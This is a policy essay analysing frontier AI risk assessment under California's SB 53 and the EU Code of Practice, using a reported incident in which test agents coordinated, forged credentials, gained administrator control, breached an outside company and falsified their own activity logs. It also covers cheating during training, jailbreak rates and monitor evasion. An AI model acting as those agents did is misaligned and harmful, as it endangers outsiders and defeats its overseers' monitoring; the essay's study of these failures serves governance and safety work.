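- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board and probing the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software service. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents started the new message board.

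Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs before the breach. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board at the time.

OpenAI's later audit found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had both increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. In the run the audit examined for unauthorised communication between agents, the overall rate stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind rose sharply. A reviewer who looked only at the overall rate would have missed this increase.

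OpenAI's staff had treated the June and July discoveries as security problems and closed the routes the agents had used. An assessor would also have had to consider the model's propensity to look for such routes, because a persistent model given the same impossible tasks was likely to look for another. The useful response would have been to pause the tests until the company understood why the agents kept looking.

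Under SB 53, the public would not have learned of any of this in time. The law's public risk reports are due when a company makes a model available to others, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

### Harm from the tests themselves

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the incidents dated back to April. The tests were misconfigured, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta disclosed a similar escape at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

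These incidents show that the standards for good testing can conflict. Removing safeguards, adding tools and allowing longer runs improve a capability test but make an accident more likely. Realistic surroundings might make it harder for a model to recognise a test, but connecting the model to the real internet puts outsiders in danger.

A developer should therefore assess a dangerous test as a risk scenario of its own before starting it. The assessment should cover what the model could reach if the sandbox failed, who would notice, and how quickly they could stop every copy. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers, so that a single software flaw isn't enough to let a model out.

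### Whether it was a "critical safety incident"

SB 53 requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois use the same definition, which covers four types of incident.

| What the definition covers | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Not covered, because nobody was hurt |
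| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Not covered, because the known harm was far below the legal minimum |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

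The incident could only qualify under the fourth alternative, and it would have to meet every part of it.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used "deceptive techniques" but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports supplied some of the missing evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding, although the falsifications they found were small, obvious trials.

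OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, whereas the law refers to deception "against the frontier developer". Both reports give this answer factual support, since neither found much sign of attempts to deceive people. But the scorer belonged to OpenAI and was part of how it checked its models. The agents also used forged credentials to take administrator control of OpenAI's own software, which is stronger evidence of deception aimed at the developer's controls. However, most hacking involves misleading a computer, so treating the forged credentials as deception could make almost any break-in by a model count as deception.

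The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack a chosen program, and OpenAI had not designed it to find out whether agents would deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena also think this requirement is arguably met.

They thought the last part, "materially increased catastrophic risk", would be the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was limited and far short of mass casualties. The August reports weaken this objection. Hundreds of agents, with nobody directing them, cooperated to gain administrator-level access to another company's live systems, and OpenAI itself called their abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". The law requires the model's conduct to demonstrate increased risk, which doesn't depend on how much damage this attack did.

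California took the narrower view. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the investigators published their reports. His conclusion was reasonable given what was public then, but the case for reporting is now considerably stronger. The state's Attorney General has announced an investigation into the hack.

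OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law. Its proposal, quoted by Engadget, would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to prove deception or catastrophic risk.

The definition settles only what a developer must report. An incident that falls outside it is still evidence of what a model tends to do, and a developer that left such an incident out of its next risk assessment would be ignoring some of the best evidence it has.

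### Speculative or foreseeable

In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction". Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the hack that they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna favours federal regulation instead. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, has suggested that companies' warnings about human extinction could be marketing. She added that a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't sell it.

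The July incident doesn't fully resolve the sceptics' doubts. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone or permanently escape human control. An assessor still has to imagine several steps between this incident and 50 deaths, none of which anyone has observed. A legal standard that relies on such steps could penalise companies for failing to predict things that experts dispute.

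Others see the incident as the kind of evidence the sceptics lacked. State Senator Scott Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). One of the investigators used the same phrase in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, adding that it might be the last such warning. California's expert working group had concluded a year earlier that evidence for loss-of-control concerns was growing, according to a California State Senate press release.

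The disagreement is partly about two different events. A model escaping a test and attacking a company without instructions is now hard to call unforeseeable, because it has happened at more than one developer. A catastrophe that begins this way is still a prediction. SB 53 requires the catastrophic risk to be both foreseeable and material, and the incidents are much stronger evidence that it is foreseeable than that it is material. A developer could therefore no longer reasonably leave the scenario out of its assessment. It could still argue that the chance of mass casualties is too small to be material, but it would need evidence about its own models and controls.

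## Estimating probability and severity

Whether a risk is material depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A developer that has written its scenarios and tested its model still has to estimate both. The Code explicitly requires this estimate, while SB 53 doesn't mention one.

### A word, a matrix or a distribution

In the AI Office's text of the Code, Measure 3.4 commits a signatory to estimating "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. The estimate must take into account the signatory's scenarios, test results and any serious incidents, but it can be expressed in almost any form. The Code's examples are a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs a phrase for probability with one for severity, and a matrix that uses numerical ranges instead of phrases. The Code also allows a probability distribution, which shows how likely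 each possible amount of harm is. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), general risk management standards are just as flexible.

A one-word risk rating is quick to read but merges probability and severity. A likely loss of €50 million and a very unlikely loss of €50 billion could both be rated "moderate", though they call for different safeguards. Two companies could also use the same word for very different levels of danger.

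A risk matrix rates probability and severity separately, but each cell can cover a very wide range. Suppose one cell covers a yearly probability of 1% to 10% and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion. Two risks in that cell could have expected losses (probability multiplied by damage) that differ a hundredfold, from €10 million to €1 billion a year.

A probability distribution conveys the most information, including a small chance of an enormous loss. But it doesn't show how good the evidence is, so a smooth curve based on five people's guesses can look just like one based on 5,000 recorded attacks.

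The Code lets companies choose only the form of their estimates, so a company that reports "moderate" must still have used state-of-the-art methods to reach that estimate.

### A worked example

Quantitative methods usually start by splitting a scenario into factors that analysts can estimate separately. Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt one major cyberattack a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and 5% of the successful attacks cause more than $1 billion in damage. Multiplying the three gives 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 such attacks a year, or one a century on average.

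If a new model doubles the groups' success rate, the figure rises to 0.02 attacks a year, so the model adds 0.01. A developer won't know the multiplier exactly. Even the biology trial left a range of 0.74 to 2.62 for AI's effect on a novice's chance of success. If the multiplier in the cyber example could be from 1 to 4, the model adds between 0 and 0.03 attacks a year.

The model might also attract more groups, or help them to choose more valuable targets.

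| Effect of the model | Attacks above $1 billion a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0 |
| Doubles the success rate | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Quadruples the success rate | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Doubles the number of groups, the success rate and the share of successes above $1 billion | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If the last row were correct, a developer that measured only the success rate would still report an added risk of 0.01 and miss most of the danger.

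The same arithmetic applies to loss of control. The number of times a company runs its model replaces the number of criminal groups, and the rate at which the model attacks outsiders replaces the success rate. Nobody has data on the next factor, the share of those attacks that would cause a catastrophe.

### Whether the added risk is "material"

SB 53 does not specify whether an extra 0.01 attacks a year is material. A company could argue that an event it expects once a century is too remote to count. The Attorney General could reply that the expected damage is at least $10 million a year, and that several companies' models might each add that much expected damage.

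The act also doesn't specify which number to use. It refers to the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. If every group used the model, a developer could count all 0.02 attacks a year, or only the 0.01 that would have failed without it. The act doesn't specify a period either. A model that adds 0.01 attacks a year adds 0.03 if it stays in use for three years.

Uncertainty about the multiplier makes this harder. A company's evidence may be compatible with both no added risk and three extra disasters a century. Reporting only the first possibility is accurate but misleading.

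### Getting estimates from experts

Records can supply some of the factors, but they are incomplete because attackers publish little about their failures and companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputations. Analysts therefore use *structured expert elicitation*, a formal procedure for collecting specialists' judgements as numbers.

The best-known version is the *Delphi method*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert privately gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Working privately makes it harder for a confident or senior person to sway the others. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

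*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter version that SaferAI tried on one step of a cyberattack. In a two-hour online workshop, security experts looked at five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from a test called Cybench. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company.

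The researchers told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts estimated the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

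The experts worked in two groups. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that solving neatly defined puzzles is weak evidence of how much a model would help with the messier work of making real malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. This difference is larger than the effect the experts attributed to the models of the time, so the estimates depended more on which experts were asked than on the AI.

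Both groups had the same scores but disagreed about what the scores meant, so more puzzles wouldn't have settled the matter. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

Recruiting more experts doesn't solve the problem either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The paper describes these figures as a summary of beliefs, not real-world frequencies. They also concern AI in general, so a developer couldn't use them to estimate how much risk its own model adds.

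### Combining the estimates

Once analysts have a range for each factor, they need a range for the total. Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest gives the extremes, but doesn't show how likely they are. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks a random value from each factor's range, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the results form a distribution that shows how likely each level of risk is.

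Two analysts could both honestly report a range of "1 to 4" for the multiplier in the worked example but get different results, because the average depends on how likely each value in the range is. If every value is equally likely, the average added risk is 0.015 attacks a year. It drops to about 0.012 if the likeliest value is 1.5 and the chances fall off in a straight line on either side.

Simulations can also go wrong by treating related factors as independent. Suppose an attack requires writing malware and then hiding it, and there is a 50% chance that the model doubles the success rate at each step. If the two effects are independent, there is a 25% chance that the model quadruples the attackers' overall success rate. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If it always helps with both steps or neither, the chance of quadrupling is 50%.

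Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume that risk factors are independent, which is rarely justified. Accounting for dependence is laborious because the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from 10 for five factors to 45 for ten.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of the factors in a risk, with arrows from each factor to the ones it affects. Analysts estimate the probability of each factor given those that affect it, such as how likely attackers are to steal data once they are inside a computer system. The diagram also lets analysts update their estimates as evidence arrives.

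Suppose the analysts in the worked example think there is a 50% chance that the model doubles the groups' success rate and a 50% chance that it makes no difference. The model then passes a hacking test. The analysts estimate that a model that helps attackers would pass 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 30% of the time. The chance that the model helps therefore rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, and the average added risk rises from 0.005 to 0.0075 attacks a year. Although the calculation is exact, the 90% and 30% are still judgements. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using Bayesian networks, which make this kind of calculation, to decide when a cyber risk has become intolerable, but acknowledges that a useful network would need many variables.

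### Nine models of cyber risk

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines all these steps in nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated these factors for attacks made without AI, then asked how they would change as AI models solved harder problems on Cybench and a second hacking test.

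Nine of the 43 security experts approached agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine risk models, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, which alone required 50 estimates from each person. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each run of the simulation drew all its values from a single expert, to avoid combining one person's optimism about one factor with another's pessimism about the next.

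For the other eight risk models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human specialist checked the answers. They compared the simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware case. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

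The study found that the AI of autumn 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies, may partly be due to the method. Rare, very expensive attacks account for much of the average damage. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which excluded some of those attacks and lowered the average.

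Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Eight of the nine results rest on simulated experts, whose totals were much lower than people's in the one case where the two could be compared. The AI models they considered are also now out of date. The finding least affected by these problems is that no single factor drove the increase across all nine cases, so a developer can't assume that testing for attackers' success rates is enough.

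### AI models as experts

Simulated experts are attractive because a developer could rerun them whenever its model changed. Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea on questions with known answers by asking panels of simulated experts to predict how well various AI systems had done on three hacking tests. Predictions from the two leading models were off by only about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. But the simulated experts estimated their own uncertainty poorly. Depending on the test, the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

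A prediction of a test score is also much easier to check than a prediction of how many criminals will attempt an attack. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the human experts for the increase in attackers and attempts that more capable AI would cause. SaferAI had found the opposite error with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore change its estimate by using a different model. Jackson and colleagues add that a capable model might detect that it is helping to assess models like itself and adjust its answers.

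A developer could reasonably use simulated experts for a first draft, or to see which factors matter most. But if it used its own model to estimate that model's danger, without a human panel for comparison, its evidence would be weak however many simulations it ran.

### What happened in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have used this approach, which they call *probabilistic risk assessment*, for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave a probability to each failure in its event trees and fault trees, then combined these probabilities. Its summary compared reactor accidents with other dangers, including meteorites, and made the accidents look extremely unlikely.

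In 1978 a review group set up by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island two months later began with minor equipment faults and operator mistakes. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. It was therefore more useful for finding a reactor's weaknesses than for measuring its safety.

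The Lewis group recommended keeping the methods, and the industry did. A later study of five American plants took several hundred experts and several years, according to Lorenz and Fritz. Engineers now use such studies to find the chains of failures that could damage a reactor's core and to add protection at the critical points. They can also use them to compare two designs, because an error in a shared assumption tends to affect both results in the same direction.

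AI developers can use probabilistic risk assessment, but they can't reuse the failure data it relies on in other fields. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one for each power of ten.

In the worked example, a band from 0.01 to 0.1 attacks a year would contain both the 0.02 and the 0.08 in the table. Such a wide band fairly reflects how little the analysts know, but a developer whose new safeguard cut the risk from 0.08 to 0.02 would still report the same band.

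### The case against numbers

Critics object that these estimates can't be checked against experience, since no AI catastrophe has happened that could show whether a developer's 0.01 should have been 0.1. Attackers also adapt, unlike pumps and valves, so an estimate of their success rates in January could be wrong by June. A figure such as 0.0117 attacks a year looks like a measurement, so a board of directors may trust it more than it should, given that it rests on guesses.

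These objections are sound, but most of them apply equally to verbal ratings. A manager who calls a risk "low" has also made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, but readers can't see them. If SaferAI's workshop had not required percentages, both groups of experts might have agreed that AI gave attackers "moderate" help, and their disagreement would have stayed hidden.

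This reply shows that words are no more reliable than numbers, but the numbers may still be wrong. How much that matters depends on how the developer uses them. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. That agreement is useful even if both estimates are wrong, but it doesn't support a claim that the total risk is low enough to release an AI model.

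A developer can reduce the danger of false precision by publishing the range, the source of each factor and a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the result changes when one factor changes. In the worked example, 5% of successful attacks caused more than $1 billion in damage. If the true share were 20%, the total would be four times as high, the same increase as from using the most pessimistic estimate of how much the model helps attackers. A company that had spent its whole budget on testing the model would learn that it also needed better data on damage.

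## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A developer that estimates its model would add 0.01 cyberattacks a year, each causing a billion dollars in damage, still has to decide whether that is too many. The answer depends on how much risk a company may impose on other people, which more testing can't determine. SB 53 leaves developers to answer this in their own frameworks, while the Code sets out how to make the decision.

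### The decision under the Code

Under Measure 4.1 in the AI Office's text, a signatory must define risk tiers for each systemic risk and be able to measure which tier a model has reached. It must define the tiers by capability but can add other measures, such as propensities or risk estimates. It can use a different kind of criterion only for risks outside the four the Code specifies, and only if tiers don't suit them.

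At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. Otherwise, a company could place a model in its top tier, and every stronger successor would fall in the same tier with no further safeguards planned. The company also has to describe which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached.

Tiers only sort models, so the company must also justify why using the tiers keeps each risk acceptable. It must do the same for the overall risk, because several risks that are each just below the acceptable limit could be unacceptable together.

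The decision must include a *safety margin*, an allowance for error. The Code lists what the margin should cover: a model's abilities may improve after the assessment, testers may have failed to draw them out, and attackers may get around the safeguards. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Suppose a company has decided to accept no more than 0.02 added attacks a year. Its best estimate for a new model is 0.01, but the plausible range runs from 0 to 0.03. To leave a serious margin, the company would compare its limit with a figure near the top of that range. The model would then exceed the limit, and the company would need stronger safeguards or better evidence. A company that uses capability tiers could leave a margin by applying a tier's safeguards early. For example, if a model reaches a tier by completing half of a set of hacking tasks, the company could apply that tier's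 safeguards at 40%.

Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before continuing. It can add safeguards, limit who gets the model, or keep it off the market, and it must then assess the risks again.

This is a strict condition, but the developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees some protection in having companies define their tiers in advance, since they then can't adjust their tolerance when a release is due. This protection is limited, because the Code requires a company to confirm its framework just two weeks before a model goes on the market, when most of the test results may already be in. A company that disliked the results could apparently redraw a tier, explain the change and release the model. The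 AI Office could reject the explanation, but it would have very little time to do so before the release.

Common rules would leave companies less freedom. OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026.

### Capability tiers

For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, has a Critical tier for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is in this tier if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

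The main advantage of a tier is that a developer can test for a capability directly. The developer doesn't need to know how many criminal groups exist or how good their victims' backups are, so it can apply a tier even when nobody can estimate the probability of the harm.

Capability tiers measure only one part of a risk, and a model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. The tier definitions also use imprecise words such as "many". OpenAI's experts reported that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical, but another company could have argued that two targets are not "many".

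If Critical was OpenAI's highest tier for cybersecurity, the Code would have required the company to define a higher one before it put Astra on the European market.

### Numerical limits

Other dangerous industries have numerical risk limits. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was then about 1 in 2,000, so the goal allowed an added risk of roughly 1 in 2 million a year.

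In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published figures for judging a yearly risk of death. It treated a risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, a risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

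The British Ministry of Defence uses the same pair of tests. Its *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* requires, at a minimum, agreement that a risk meets the tolerability criteria and is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) before it is accepted. An AI developer that followed this approach couldn't stop improving its safeguards just because the risk had fallen below its limit.

The HSE also proposed a limit for disasters, which are closer to the harms in the AI laws. Under this limit, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site would be intolerable if there were more than a 1 in 5,000 (0.0002) chance of it each year. An added 0.01 attacks a year would be fifty times that limit if each attack killed 50 people instead of costing $1 billion.

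A numerical limit lets outsiders see how much risk a company accepts and compare that with what its rivals accept. But current estimates for AI are far too rough to show that a model meets a limit as low as the HSE's. A developer that estimates between 0 and 0.03 attacks a year can't tell whether the true figure is above or below 0.0002.

It is also unclear what an AI limit should apply to. The nuclear goal protects people near one plant, while a model could endanger people anywhere. If all 340 million Americans faced an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 2 million, about 170 would die each year on average. A limit for each model would also let the total risk grow with the number of models. Ten models that each just met the HSE's figure would together cause the kind of disaster it covers once every 500 years on average.

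### Comparison with models already available

A developer can instead estimate only the *marginal risk*, the danger a new model adds beyond that of models people can already use. If criminals can download a free model that gives them the same help, keeping a new one off the market protects few people. As with reactor designs, comparing risks is also easier than estimating them in absolute terms.

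Every release raises the baseline, so one company can justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, and the rival can then do the same. OpenAI wrote in its framework, as quoted by AiNews, that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each step could look reasonable even if no company would have accepted the total increase in risk at the start.

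The Code's route for "similarly safe or safer" models is a version of this approach. A company compares its new model with a *safe reference model*, which will usually be one of its own because the company must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well. Besides meeting the condition on new scenarios, the new model can't score higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the company can skip outside evaluations and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

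This saves effort on models that probably add little danger, but the reference model may not have been thoroughly assessed itself. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without a full assessment under the Code, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Risk can also build up over repeated comparisons, because the Code doesn't clearly prevent a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one. If each new model carried 5% more risk than the last, the increase might never look material, but after ten models the risk would be 63% higher. A company can avoid this by comparing every new model with the last one that went through the full process and by tracking the total increase.

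### Weighing risk against benefit

Medicines regulators accept a serious side effect in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill. By the same reasoning, a developer could accept more risk from a model that does more good. Even the most dangerous abilities can have real benefits. During one test, Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. Other OpenAI agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

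Suppose a model adds 0.01 attacks a year that cost $2 billion each, for an expected loss of $20 million, and helps defenders prevent $50 million of damage. Releasing it looks worthwhile. If the true figure is 0.03 attacks, the expected loss is $60 million, which exceeds the benefit. The developer would make this judgement about its own product, and it would receive the revenue while strangers bore most of the risk.

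A company can also overstate the benefits by counting irrelevant ones. OpenAI mentions new treatments for diseases in its November proposal, but a developer can usually offer a model to medical researchers without letting the public use it for hacking. The relevant benefits are those people would lose if the company restricted the dangerous ability.

Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits. A signatory might try to include them in its criteria, but it would still have to show that the risk itself is acceptable.

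No single method is enough. Tiers are the most workable basis for a decision today, and a company that also sets a numerical limit, even a rough one, has to explain why it chose those tiers. Comparisons with another model are safest when that model was itself fully assessed. Weighing benefits is most useful for deciding who should have access to a dangerous capability, because the defenders who need it are far fewer than the model's customers.

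### Counting the safeguards

For a model in a high tier, the developer tests how well the safeguards withstand attack and then estimates the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Code requires the developer to consider how often people have already got around the safeguards and how likely those safeguards are to become less effective.

If a model would add 0.03 attacks a year and its safeguards stop 90% of criminals, the residual risk appears to be 0.003 attacks a year. It is probably higher, because the criminals who get past the safeguards are likely to be the most skilled, and they would also do the most damage.

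OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works once will often work again.

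Refusal is also only one layer of defense. OpenAI uses separate software to detect harmful requests and watches for suspicious accounts, so the 8.5% isn't the share of attacks that would succeed. If a second layer stopped nine-tenths of the attacks that got past the first, less than 1% would succeed. But more would succeed if the same trick defeated both layers, and splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces might do that. A developer therefore has to test attacks against all the layers together as well as against each one separately.

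### A safety case

The developer has to use its tests, estimates and safeguards to justify going ahead. One way is to write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

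If a developer's tests show that its model can supply the skill the freight gang lacked, the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable. Its case then depends on the safeguards.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next six months, customers' use of the model will add attacks like the freight attack at a rate below 0.001 a year |
| Argument | The gang needs an account. A filter blocks most hacking requests, and monitors close the account before the gang can finish |
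| Evidence | Paid testers tried 400 times to make the model complete the missing step. They succeeded twice, and the monitors caught both attempts within an hour |
| First rebuttal | Criminals have more time than the testers and can share methods that work |
| Reply | The company will repeat the tests every month, and will switch off the model's hacking tools if any method works reliably |
| Second rebuttal | Thieves who stole the model would face neither the filter nor the monitors |
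| Reply | The claim covers only customers' use, and the company has a separate case for theft |

The layout makes it easy to see that the weak point is the evidence for the monitors. The filter let through 0.5% of attempts, so a gang that tried 100 times would have about a 39% chance of getting past it at least once. The case therefore depends on the monitors, but the only evidence for them is that they caught two attempts out of two. That result is compatible with monitors that catch only 22% of such attempts. Before release, the company should turn the filter off, stage many more attacks and count how many the monitors catch.

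The test results also don't establish the claimed figure of 0.001 attacks a year. For that, the company would need to estimate how many gangs would try and how much damage they would do. A safety case can show that a model is within a limit, but somebody still has to defend the choice of limit.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case written just before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both the Californian law and the Code, applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. It may not cover a research model still in training.

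On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called those an "aspirational north star". It doubted that developers could yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

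The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, under which developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody could edit them. A live monitor would alert the staff on call and automatically pause a run before it could do harm. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which they would block it.

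Several of these measures address what went wrong in July, when staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue. Requiring a run to stop at a fixed level leaves less to the judgement of an employee on a night shift. But the proposal covers only this stage of training, and a company that writes and approves its own document can make it lenient.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The company had also begun having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems.

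### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

A good way to check a decision is to look for the evidence that would have changed it. The Code similarly requires a signatory to report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the preliminary results as one reason for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

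The evidence for the classification is fairly clear. If Astra had failed to break into hardened software after a serious effort to help it, OpenAI would have had much less reason to call it Critical.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its announcements give no threshold for that judgment. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the model's refusal rate had been 80% instead of 91.5%.

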